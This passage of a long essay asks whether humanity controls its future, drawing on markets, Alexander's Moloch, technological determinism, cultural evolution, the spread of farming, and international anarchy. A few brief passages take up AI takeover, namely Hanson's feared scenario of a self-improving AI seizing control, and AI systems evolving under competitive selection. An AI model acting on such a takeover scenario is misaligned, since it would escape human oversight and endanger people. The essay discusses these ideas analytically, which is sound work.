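People in the film have little control over their lives, even though they choose jobs and order dinner much as people do outside it. Someone who wants only the experience of eating a steak can get it quite reliably for as long as the machines allow it. But most people want more than experiences. A farmer in the simulation who wants to grow wheat never grows any, and she can't correct the failure because, from everything she can see, the harvest went well.

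Garfinkel's comparison is less convincing about the long run. Perhaps neither the hunter-gatherers nor the people in the pods control what happens in the long run, but the hunter-gatherers' descendants were free to form states, learn about the atmosphere and sign treaties. Apart from a few rebels who escape, the people in the pods and their children can't organise anything outside the simulation.

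## Markets and technological change

Most of Garfinkel's examples of outcomes that nobody chose are very old, but markets produce such outcomes every day, and economists can explain quite precisely how.

### How a price change spreads

In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell uses car batteries to explain prices. A battery manufacturer doesn't need to know how miners extract lithium, only what the lithium costs. A car manufacturer needs to know only the price of the battery, not even the price of lithium.

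Suppose that miners sell 100,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year at $10 per kilogram, and a flood closes a mine that produced 12,000 of those tonnes. (All the figures here are invented.) Some battery makers would rather pay extra than leave a factory idle, so they bid the price up. For each dollar per kilogram that the price rises, buyers want 2,000 tonnes less and the remaining miners produce 1,000 tonnes more.

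| Price per kg | Tonnes buyers want | Tonnes miners offer | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| $12 | 96,000 | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| $14 | 92,000 | 92,000 | 0 |

The price stops rising at $14. A battery that uses 40 kg of lithium carbonate now costs $160 more to make, and car makers pass some of this on. One family keeps its diesel car for another year. A company that stores electricity for the grid switches to sodium batteries. A mine on another continent reopens, though it would lose money at $12. None of the people involved needs to know about the flood, and nobody decided that the world would use 92,000 tonnes that year or who would go without the other 8,000.

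The economist Friedrich Hayek built much of his case for markets on this process. As Farrell summarises him, a complex economy depends on "tacit knowledge", which people have from experience and rarely write down, and there is too much of it for one brain to hold. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. Hayek called the result a spontaneous order, meaning one that people's actions produce without anyone designing it. A footpath across a field can form in the same way, as each walker takes the shortest dry route.

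On this account, a planner who tried to set the 92,000 tonnes directly would probably do worse than the market, because she would have to find out about the sodium batteries and the closed mine. This supports the claim that nobody chooses the outcome. But someone could accept this argument against choosing every quantity and still think that people can choose a few important ones.

Hayek also accepted that markets are incapable of justice, and Farrell says he celebrated this. The family with the diesel car may need a new one more than someone buying a third car, but the price depends only on what each will pay. So a market can be orderly without bringing people closer to a shared goal.

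### What competition removes

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives a much darker account in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going even though everyone in it hates it. He doesn't think Moloch exists, and describes the system as an agent to emphasize how little it resembles one.

One of his examples is a fiercely competitive garment industry. To put numbers on it, suppose ten firms each make shirts for $9.50 and sell them for $10. One firm abolishes rest breaks, which saves 80 cents a shirt, and cuts its price to $9.40. It now earns 70 cents a shirt instead of 50 and takes customers from its rivals. A rival that matches the price but keeps the breaks loses 10 cents on every shirt. Once all the surviving firms have abolished breaks, competition pushes the price down to about $9.20, and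 they earn 50 cents a shirt again.

In the fishing example, an owner who held back was poorer but still had a fleet, whereas a garment maker who keeps the breaks may eventually go out of business. The breaks can therefore disappear even if no existing owner is willing to abolish them, as long as new owners willing to operate without them keep entering the industry. This is selection, the spread of whatever survives and copies itself best, whether or not anyone wants it.

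Alexander generalises from such cases that when people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing another, those who make the sacrifice prosper and the others die out. Everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before, but they have all lost whatever they sacrificed. He says they are also all worse off in absolute terms, which isn't quite right for the garment industry, because customers now pay 80 cents less for a shirt. Workers benefit from the lower price too, but their savings probably don't make up for working without breaks.

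He then asks why people haven't already lost everything that competition doesn't reward, and he finds four reasons:

- **Spare resources.** People can afford some waste while there is plenty to go round. Alexander compares the present to the period just after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat.
- **Physical limits.** A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon find that they produced less.
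- **Competition to please people.** A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept.
- **Coordination.** People can agree on rules and enforce them, as a school does against cheating.

Alexander thinks coordination is the only good reason for hope, and he expects new technology to weaken the other reasons. A coffee plantation, for example, serves its customers only as long as their wishes affect its profits. If it finds a pesticide that raises its yield but makes coffee drinkers ill, and they don't know about it, competition will push it to use the pesticide. Similarly, a baby boom that left five people competing for each job would push down wages, and a robot that could pick coffee might end the need for workers.

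How far this goes depends on facts the essay doesn't establish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, says one would have to look at how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are. In the garment industry, the outcome depends on the 80 cents. If tired workers spoiled a dollar's worth of cloth for every shirt they finished, firms that gave breaks would win.

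*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would nearly solve the problem. Whether it would probably depends on how many people are harmed. An owner who counts a stranger's loss at 5% of their own will still take a $2 gain that costs nine strangers $1 each, because 5% of $9 is only 45 cents. The same owner will refuse it if it costs a hundred strangers $1 each, because 5% of $100 is $5. Such kindness helps the garment makers less, because the kind ones may go bankrupt.

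Alexander's remedy is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the entire universe to look after human values. Carlsmith equates this with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, and thinks Alexander is accepting a substantial risk of getting a Stalin. Still, the proposal makes sense only if someone could, in principle, bring competition under control. Alexander also compares institutions to rivers, whose course people can predict from the terrain, and adds that people can dig canals, though they do so only when they have an incentive.

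### Engineers, boats and the sea

Lee makes a similar claim about technology in *Are We Losing Control?* For most of his forty years as an engineer, he thought of the software he designed as his own creation. He now compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries while ignoring the farms, the car and the economy that put the food within reach. He calls this mistake "digital creationism", the belief that every feature of a technology results from someone's deliberate decision. In his view, engineers are "agents of mutation" in a Darwinian process. The variations they introduce depend more on their programming languages and tools than on their intentions, and the surrounding culture affects which variations survive at least as much as the design does. He suggests that teenagers may have done more to shape Facebook than its engineers did.

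Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote of Brittany's fishing boats that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". He reasoned that builders copied every boat from another, and that nobody copied a badly made boat because it sank after a voyage or two.

But the sea only eliminates boats that sink. It doesn't determine how many of the others people build, or whether they use them for fishing or smuggling. A builder who understands why boats capsize can also reject a bad design before anyone drowns, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. And if the harbour authority refuses to let boats leave without life jackets, its inspectors are selecting boats too. People who can set the standard a design has to meet may have considerable control over a technology, much as dog breeders do over dogs without designing any genes.

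Lee is more convincing about the wider effects of a technology, which its builders often can't test in advance. He thinks privacy laws have done little because they assume that changing how companies and engineers behave is enough. Users give up their privacy even when the small print tells them what will happen to their data. He therefore wants laws aimed at users as well, for example to educate them. He also argues that technology and culture shape each other in a loop, so intervening at any point can change the outcome. Changing the outcome amounts to control only if people can reliably get the change they want.

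### Is the course of technology fixed?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course people can do little to change, and that society has to adapt to it. The title of *The Future of AI is Already Written* (2025), an essay from the AI company Mechanize, expresses the view about as strongly as possible. Determinists often point to simultaneous inventions. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day, so the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time without Bell. This is good evidence that no single inventor controls what people invent, but much weaker evidence about whether people have to adopt an invention or what they do with it.

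An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, argues the opposite, that the fate of AI will come from the uses humans design for it and that "we are still driving the story". But the garment makers also designed their own working day, and they still couldn't keep the breaks. People can design each use of a technology and still have no control over the combined effect.

Competition makes a technology hard to resist when people who refuse it lose business to rivals and nobody can stop those rivals from using it. An accountant who insists on paper ledgers might take five times as long as one with a spreadsheet, and her clients can easily leave. A monk who keeps his monastery's accounts by hand is just as slow, but he has no rivals, so he can carry on. If accountants needed a licence and the licensing body banned spreadsheets, the profession could probably keep to paper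 for a while, at least until clients began sending their books abroad.

The course of technological change also looks less fixed when it is described in more detail. Nearly every country adopted electricity, and one that refused would have fallen far behind. But some countries supply it at about 230 volts and others at about 120, and some have a publicly owned grid while others leave it to private firms. Governments could decide many of these details, but probably not whether to have electricity at all. This may be the reverse of the situation of Chin and colleagues' shepherd, who controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

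### Markets and corporations as artificial intelligences

Grace's example of corporations, which already pursue their own goals with more than human abilities, is one of several comparisons between AI and existing institutions. A popular joke in Silicon Valley depicts a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, hiding behind a smiley face. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older systems of a similar kind, which also condense the knowledge of millions of people into usable forms such as prices or official categories. Farrell writes that people couldn't live their present lives without such systems, but are at the mercy of things no individual can understand. They tend to notice this when they lose a job because of economic change or when an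 official puts them in the wrong category.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi dates the "Singularity", the moment when inhuman intelligence is supposed to transform the world, to the Industrial Revolution. In a note on the essay, Shalizi (2023) adds the corporation and the state to the list of monsters. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, though he doesn't mean they are literally artificial intelligences.

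Farrell says that none of these systems, LLMs included, is actually intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. In *AI as social technology* (2026), he and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their comparison with markets is meant to make AI seem less like a new ruler. It gives no reason to accept the version of the no-control objection on which markets are artificial minds that took control two centuries ago and left none for newer ones to take.

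The comparison also groups corporations with markets, although the two differ greatly in how they relate to control. A mining company has directors, accounts and a way of adopting goals, so it can be a group agent and have institutional control. If it poisons a river, the people downstream can sue it, and its shareholders can replace the directors. Nobody is in charge of the lithium market, so when the price rises there is nobody to sue or replace.

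It may fail for AI as well. Developers now build LLMs into systems that pursue an assigned goal over many steps, and these systems seem to meet List's conditions for agency at least as well as a thermostat does. Markets and states need people to operate, as Shalizi notes, while an AI system could in principle operate without them.

Democracy also suggests that people are not entirely helpless, since they can use one of these systems to restrain another. Farrell says that, when democracy works well, it helps people organise around shared problems and use the state's resources to solve them.

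### Choosing outcomes and choosing rules

As with the spread of slavery, the fact that no one chose the $14 price doesn't show that no one could have changed it. A government with a large enough stockpile could have sold 12,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate after the flood and kept the price at $10 for a year. If a government had such a stockpile but didn't sell because $14 seemed tolerable, it had some control over the price and didn't use it.

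Individual buyers mostly couldn't have, any more than one farmer can set the price of wheat.

States can do much more, partly because markets depend on law. Nobody can sell ore until the law determines who owns it, and few people would buy shares in a mine if they could lose their house when it failed. A state can also tax a market, ration what it sells, or close it. In 1942 the US War Production Board stopped civilian car production so that the factories could make weapons.

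Rules that look like technicalities can matter a great deal. *AI as social technology* describes how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that people could buy it without inspecting it. The grades helped honest traders, but they also let the owners of grain elevators, the warehouses that bought farmers' crops, profit by mixing grades. Suppose the top grade may contain up to 2% dirt and the second grade up to 4%. An owner buys 100 bushels with 1% dirt at the top price and 50 bushels with 4% dirt at the lower price. The mixture has 3 bushels of dirt in 150, or 2%, so the owner can sell all of it at the top price.

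The farmers felt the owners were robbing them but found it hard to campaign against something so technical. No one set the price of wheat, but people set the grades, and other people could change the rules. Illinois began to regulate the elevators in 1871, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's right to limit what the owners charged for storage.

Someone who controls the rules can sometimes control an overall result without controlling its parts. Suppose a single government ruled the whole world and wanted to reduce lithium use from 92,000 to 86,000 tonnes. A tax of $9 per kilogram would achieve this. Buyers would pay $17 per kilogram, which is $3 more than before, so they would want 6,000 tonnes less. Miners would receive $8, which is $6 less than before, so they would produce 6,000 tonnes less. The government wouldn't have to know which families would put off buying a car.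 It also wouldn't have to get the tax right the first time, since it could raise the tax if use fell too little.

Firms can lobby against such a tax. It would raise $774 million a year, which is less than 40 cents for each of the world's roughly 2 billion households. Repealing it would give the miners more than $500 million a year. A dozen mining companies could each afford many lobbyists, while few people would write a letter over 40 cents. If the miners reliably got their way, they would control the rules. This is a different complaint from the objection that nobody controls them, and perhaps a more common one.

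Firms can also move abroad. A tax of $9 per kilogram adds $360 to the cost of a battery, so a manufacturer has a reason to leave if moving costs less than that per battery. The government can charge the same tax on imported batteries, but that protects its factories only in sales at home. It therefore has a fair amount of control over what its citizens drive, but much less over how much lithium the world mines. The Chicago elevators were easier to regulate because they had to stay where the railways met the lake.

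One of Alexander's traps is the competition between governments for firms that can relocate. If one government cuts taxes to attract them, others have to follow or lose them, and all may end up with about as many firms as before and less revenue. A government that wants to keep a profitable technology out of use faces the same pressure. It needs cooperation from the other places where firms could take the technology, or it has to be such a large customer that the firms can't afford to lose its business.

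## Biological and cultural evolution

The garment makers lost their rest breaks because firms without breaks took over the industry. The same process can change genes, customs, institutions and values over hundreds of generations, often too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and the fittest variants spread the most. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, points out that economies and technologies can meet these conditions too. Customs can also meet them, because people learn customs from one another.

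### How a custom takes over

Suppose 1% of the families in a region drink tea and therefore boil their water. They raise 2.2 children to adulthood on average, while other families raise 2. Tea drinkers marry among themselves, and all children drink what their parents drank. The ratio of tea-drinking families to other families then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For tea drinkers to go from 1% to 99% of families, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1 generations, or about 96.

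| Generation | Share of families that drink tea |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | just under 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

At 25 years per generation, this takes about 2,400 years. In the first generation the share rises from 1% to 1.1%, which is one more family in a thousand. Tea drinking can spread this way without anyone knowing about germs or wanting it to spread.

Customs can also spread because people copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, or because societies that have them grow at the expense of others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses a possible example in Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution, WEIRD Societies*. For much of human history people believed in weak and whimsical gods, but people all over the world now believe in gods that can reward them after death. If this belief makes strangers deal more honestly with each other,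 societies that hold it may grow larger and absorb their neighbours. Scholars disagree about whether belief in these gods came before or after large societies.

*Cultural Evolution and its Discontents* takes a darker view, comparing ideologies to parasites that have "blindly evolved to exploit us for their own survival". Selection can favour a harmful custom, but it also favoured boiling water, so the fact that a custom evolved is weak evidence of whether it serves the people who follow it.

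A habit can spread through drift even if it has no advantage. For example, one of the 20 potters in a village might paint a spiral under the handle of each pot. If the spiral doesn't affect sales and each new potter copies an old one at random, eventually either every potter will paint it or none will. The chance that they all will is 1 in 20, the share of potters who painted it at first. If only one potter in 20,000 painted it, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, so a new habit is much more likely to take over by luck in a small group.

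### What farming did to people

The spread of farming is probably the best historical test of whether people could choose their way of life over the long run. It took thousands of years and changed almost everything about how people lived, and archaeologists can measure some of its effects.

In most places, people became shorter. Height is a rough guide to health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow less. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites 14 analyses that found a decline in height, from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The decline was especially large in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* estimates it at about 9 cm for men. Height stayed the same or rose in some regions, and a few of these cases involved wet rice farming.

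*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and infections caught in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) describe 6,000 years of gradual recovery, based on 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe.

Farming probably also meant more work than foraging, although the evidence comes mostly from people alive today. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that farmers can be more active than foragers and that their children generally start work at a younger age. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less leisure time. But activity varies a lot within both groups, and modern foragers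 often live on land that other people did not want, so they are an imperfect guide to the Stone Age.

Farming seems to have made great inequality easier but not inevitable. A family can store grain, fence off a field and leave both to its children, which is harder to do with a herd of wild deer. Archaeologists who compare house sizes generally find wider gaps among farmers than among foragers. But the gaps often widened long after farming began, and some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves.

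### Whether anyone chose it

Farming could spread despite these drawbacks because it produced more people. A study of the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, found that early farmers had smaller bodies while their population grew. It suggests their bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into reproduction. According to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, settled life shortens the gap between births.

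Farming became the main source of food in India's fertile north between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, a span of roughly 160 generations. If farmers went from 1% to 99% of the population in that time, they needed an advantage of only about 6% a generation. Real populations also moved, fought and intermarried, so this calculation mainly shows that a small advantage can be enough.

Assadi thinks competition for land drove the change. Farming societies could feed more people from the same area, so they tended to win when they fought foragers over it, and the foragers had to migrate, die or start farming. For example, a valley might feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. The foragers may be taller and have more free time, but if the farmers next door fill their own valley and then want the foragers' valley, they outnumber the foragers ten to one. The foragers could protect themselves by planting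 crops. But once their descendants number 500, they can't go back to foraging, because it would feed only a fifth of them.

Ancient DNA suggests that farmers displaced foragers across much of Europe, where the first farmers descended largely from people who had come from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. In parts of the Near East, local foragers seem to have taken up farming themselves. So some people chose to plant crops, but nobody chose between a world of foragers and a world of farmers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

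More foresight might not have prevented the spread of farming. Suppose 99 of every 100 bands had understood where farming would lead and sworn never to farm. If the remaining band's descendants had a 10% growth advantage each generation, they would make up half the population after about 48 generations. The oath would have changed whose descendants became farmers, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the world from adopting farming. That would have required people to find and restrain farmers on several continents, and Assadi notes that Stone Age technology made global coordination impossible.

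Farming therefore supports Garfinkel's claim about the distant past quite strongly. Individual foragers had a good deal of control over their daily lives, but humanity had no control over whether farming would spread. Farming is weaker evidence about the present, because people can now contact even distant groups, which gives them options that the foragers did not have.

### Hanson on fear of the future

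In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson expects economic and technological change to become more than fifty times faster over the next century or so, and culture to change faster with it. At fifty times the present pace, someone with 60 years left to live would see 3,000 years' worth of change. They would share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values might seem as odd to them as ours would to a Babylonian.

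He thinks this is close to the AI outcome people fear most, in which a single system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. The main differences he sees are that AI descendants are made of metal, that they arrive faster, and that one AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the ordinary future, older people might at least retire on their investments, though he thinks that is far from certain.

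The difference over property is large, since people who keep their investments are much better off than people who are dead. Hanson shows that anyone who fears AI only because its values would be strange should also fear a future without AI, but he does not show that most people fear AI only for that reason.

His comparison also assumes that AIs start out fairly similar to people. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that culture, rather than DNA, has carried most of what shapes human behaviour for at least ten thousand years, so AIs that absorb human culture are descendants in the sense he cares about. In *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, a critic identifies the assumption of similarity and replies that current training is far from producing anything like a well-behaved human.

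Hanson also doubts that people can do much about where they are heading. *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night. They can't choose the river, but if they see a rock to the left they can swim to the right. He thinks people coordinate badly, especially over large distances and long periods, and that today's world is "very nearly what it would be if our distant ancestors had done nothing" to influence it. That claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun history without the ancestors' efforts. And a swimmer who reliably avoids the rocks does control whether they hit one, even if they can't control where the river goes.

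### Selection that is too weak

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson worries that culture no longer faces enough selection. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine or disease soon weakened any culture that adopted a ruinous custom, and its neighbours took its place. These cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. People are now so rich, healthy and peaceful that cultures rarely die. Meanwhile, the circumstances cultures face change much faster. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, whereas population used to double about once every thousand years.

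Hanson thinks selection still works well on things that people or firms can vary separately, such as business methods, but poorly on norms that everyone has to share. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and economy and eventually halt innovation. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), who double every twenty years, would then dominate. Fifteen doublings in 300 years would turn 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish in North America, into 13 billion. This assumes that they find enough land and that their children don't leave. Hanson expects these groups to grow rich, form a single culture and start drifting as well.

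*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* follows the steps this far but finds it unclear why the drift is a problem. Hanson answers that lineages that don't reproduce well disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs their lineage to survive. This gives people without that goal less reason to worry. Even people who share his goal don't have to wait for failing cultures to die out, because a country can notice that its birth rate is falling and try to raise it, though such attempts have had modest results so far.

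His own remedies include splitting the world into many isolated cultures, or reviving poverty, war and disease, which he admits would cause severe harm. He isn't sure that even these would work.

People chose some of what Hanson calls drift. He blames much of it on cultural activists, who campaigned for big changes and often got them. Perhaps nobody intended the combined result, but people who deliberately changed a particular norm at least influenced that norm, and some may have controlled it. If selection on culture has become weak, people have more room to change their customs deliberately than peasants had, because a harmful choice is less likely to destroy their society.

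### Selection that is too strong

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) concerns the opposite danger. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can copy minds as easily as software. Some minds spend part of their time on music, jokes and friendship, while others only work. If leisure no longer helps anyone earn a living, the minds that only work can pay for more copies of themselves, and they gradually replace the rest. In another of his scenarios, minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until perhaps nothing conscious is left, though the economy might look impressive throughout.

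He argues that, under such conditions, only global coordination could save what people value. A single country that protected its music lovers would shrink relative to countries that didn't, much as the bands that refused to farm would have. Without stopping evolution, the coordinating body could change which minds have an advantage, for example by taxing those that only work and subsidising the others. As with the garment makers' breaks, how much selection would remove depends on how large a competitive disadvantage the things people value create.

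Copying would also make the process much faster. Hendrycks notes that biologists have seen meaningful changes in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and thinks that AIs could evolve even faster. If a generation of AI systems lasted six months, 96 generations would take 48 years, compared with 2,400 for the tea drinkers. Despite his concern about selection, Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that "as of now, we are still in command".

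Hanson and Bostrom could both be right, but about different periods. Assadi gives two reasons why competition might become strong again after a weak period. First, if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from fixed resources, incomes must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push them down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for any set of institutions to outcompete the others and spread everywhere. If progress slowed, there would be enough time for this selection to happen.

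### How far human values can drift

One person who replied to Garfinkel doubted that human values would change without limit if technology stood still, saying that people 150,000 years ago and people now don't seem so different on an absolute scale. Garfinkel agreed that values wouldn't drift arbitrarily far and added that farming and modern industry had changed the world much more than random changes in values had.

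Hanson sees no obvious limit to the range of values that human culture can produce. Garfinkel thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards some values, and that AI systems need not share them. Both views have some merit. Human societies have approved of slavery and human sacrifice, so biology allows a wide range of values, but it would be hard to find a society in which parents generally didn't care what happened to their children. An AI could be indifferent to children unless somebody made sure it wasn't. So people who mainly fear that future agents will have very different and very bad values have a reason to single out AI, as Garfinkel accepts. Genetic engineering might also weaken the biological limits on human values.

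Another participant offered a counterexample to the idea that technology matters more than values. For centuries, vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China, even the parts of southern China with a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel accepts that such differences can be important and lasting, but he thinks technology matters more over longer periods. He guesses that the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have been less than half as different if technology and the economy had not changed. He also thinks farmers' values changed in significant part because their way of life had, and that people weren't led to farming by becoming keener on slavery or less worried about disease.

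If this is right, steering the future may depend more on which technologies people adopt than on what they teach their children. Hanson provides some evidence that people can also influence which technologies get adopted. He complains that fifty years ago the public saw a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly and, in effect, voted against it.

### A worse future and a less free one

Much of this argument is about whether the future will be bad by present standards. Garfinkel separates that question from whether people will be less free to choose their future. If a passing trader leaves foragers a medicine that saves their children, for example, they get a better future without having chosen it. Garfinkel also thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the foragers' values, even if we have at least as much choice about AI as they had about farming.

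The person who had raised the question of values then conceded having taken "humanity" to mean people alive today. On that reading, humanity loses control whenever its descendants disagree with it, so no generation could be free without taking control from the one before. It seems better to ask whether people at each time can set goals and reach them. By that test, Hanson's prediction about strange descendants doesn't imply a loss of control, but Bostrom's does, because his music lovers can see what is happening and can't stop it.

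### Slow and partial control

Slow selection gives people time to notice a change, but a policy against the change may have to last as long as the advantage does. Almost no state has lasted ninety-six generations, so people probably cannot reliably keep a favoured custom rare for that long.

Some customs are much easier to change. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, partly because a family that stopped on its own risked leaving its daughter without a husband. From the 1890s, reformers set up associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In many places the custom disappeared within a generation or so.

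Like the foragers, the families had a collective action problem, but families elsewhere that kept binding feet gained no power to take over the villages that had stopped. The association needed only enough families for their children to marry one another, while the foragers' oath would have had to include everyone who might farm. A country that gives up a custom its rivals still draw military strength from is closer to the foragers' position.

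## International anarchy and the lack of a common decision-maker

No authority above states can make decisions for them and enforce those decisions. A country threatened by its neighbour, for example, has no equivalent of the police to call. Scholars of international relations call this international anarchy, though they don't mean chaos by it.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known account of the effects of international anarchy in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Since nobody else will reliably protect a state, each has to provide for its own safety, which Waltz calls self-help. Governments therefore buy weapons, look for allies and worry that a deal may help a rival more than it helps them, even if they would all prefer a world in which nobody had to. Waltz compares this to a market, where firms that only want a profit together produce a price.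 In the same way, states that only want to be safe can produce an arms race.

In his theory, states that ignore these pressures suffer for it, as the garment makers who kept rest breaks did. But conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, so selection among states is probably much weaker than among garment makers.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepts that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed, but he doubts that the conditions realism assumes have changed enough. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* gives his answer to people who put their hopes in the spread of democracy, which is that without an outside authority, "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy".

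### Two states and one new weapon

States that want only safety can still make each other less safe, because policies that increase one state's security tend to reduce that of others (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation under the security dilemma*).

Suppose states A and B share a border and neither wants the other's land. Engineers then invent a missile that can destroy an air force before it takes off. The table gives invented figures for each state's chance of suffering a devastating attack in the next ten years.

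| | B holds back | B builds the missile |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2% for both | 10% for A, 1% for B |
| A builds the missile | 1% for A, 10% for B | 6% for both |

A's government doesn't know what B will do. Building the missile would cut A's risk from 2% to 1% if B holds back, and from 10% to 6% if B builds. So A builds, and announces that the missile is purely for defence. B's government can't rely on this, because the missile would be just as useful in an attack, so B builds too. Both states now face a risk of 6%, up from 2%, and have paid for the missiles. Neither wants a war, but the risk is higher because in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other destroys its air force.

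Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when a state gains less by exploiting others, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Suppose, for example, that other countries form an alliance against any state that builds alone, raising that state's risk from 1% to 3%. A would now rather hold back as long as B does. But if A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is secretly building, A will build, because its risk is 3.9% if it builds and 4.4% if it holds back. If A thinks the chance is only 10%, it will hold back, because its risk is then 3.3% if it builds and 2.8% if it holds back. The two options are equally risky when the chance is 20%. Inspectors with no power to punish could therefore prevent the arms race by keeping each government's suspicion below that level.

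The dilemma also eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In the Cold War, submarines helped with the first condition. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), American war plans before the mid-1960s leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, including missiles on submarines that an enemy had almost no hope of finding in time. Land-based missiles in hardened silos could also survive, but a large number of them would threaten the other side with a first strike. The superpowers were in anarchy throughout, so anarchy can't by itself determine how dangerous their rivalry was. Even so, the rivalry didn't become cheap or safe, and the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986.

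### What a common decision-maker would need

To decide for humanity, a body would need a way to reach decisions, the authority to bind those who disagree, and the means to enforce its decisions. For the ten fishing fleets, someone would have to set the levy of 3, the levy would have to bind even the owners who opposed it, and someone would have to collect it.

The voting rule alone can make a large difference to how often a group of powers can act together. Suppose ten powers are considering an agreement, and each has an 80% chance of favouring it in any given year, independently of the others. A body that requires unanimity could adopt the agreement in only about 11% of years, whereas one that requires a majority of six could adopt it in about 97%.

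The United Nations is the obvious candidate for a common decision-maker. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the UN and its predecessor, the League of Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. The UN General Assembly gives each of 193 member states one vote and decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, but it can only make recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget.

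The Security Council has more authority. Under the UN Charter, all UN members must carry out its decisions on peace and security, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In February 2022 eleven Council members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly then made the same demand by 141 votes to 5, but Russia did not comply.

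The Council is weakest at enforcement. Under the Charter, members were supposed to sign agreements to make troops available to it, but none ever has, so the Council depends on volunteers. In 1990 it authorised members to force Iraq out of Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States did so the next year. Iraq had no veto, and no permanent member was willing to use one on its behalf. The Council can therefore act as a common decision-maker towards most states if none of the five permanent members objects and some state is willing to fight. It can't do so towards the five themselves, which have almost all the world's nuclear weapons.

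Abolishing the veto might not help much. Without it, the great powers might not have joined the United Nations, just as the United States never joined the League of Nations. A vote to use force against a nuclear power could also start the war that the Security Council exists to prevent. And any of the five permanent members can block an amendment to remove the veto.

### The singleton

The UN lacks the two powers that a common decision-maker would need for the world to be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It cannot prevent every threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it cannot effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory.

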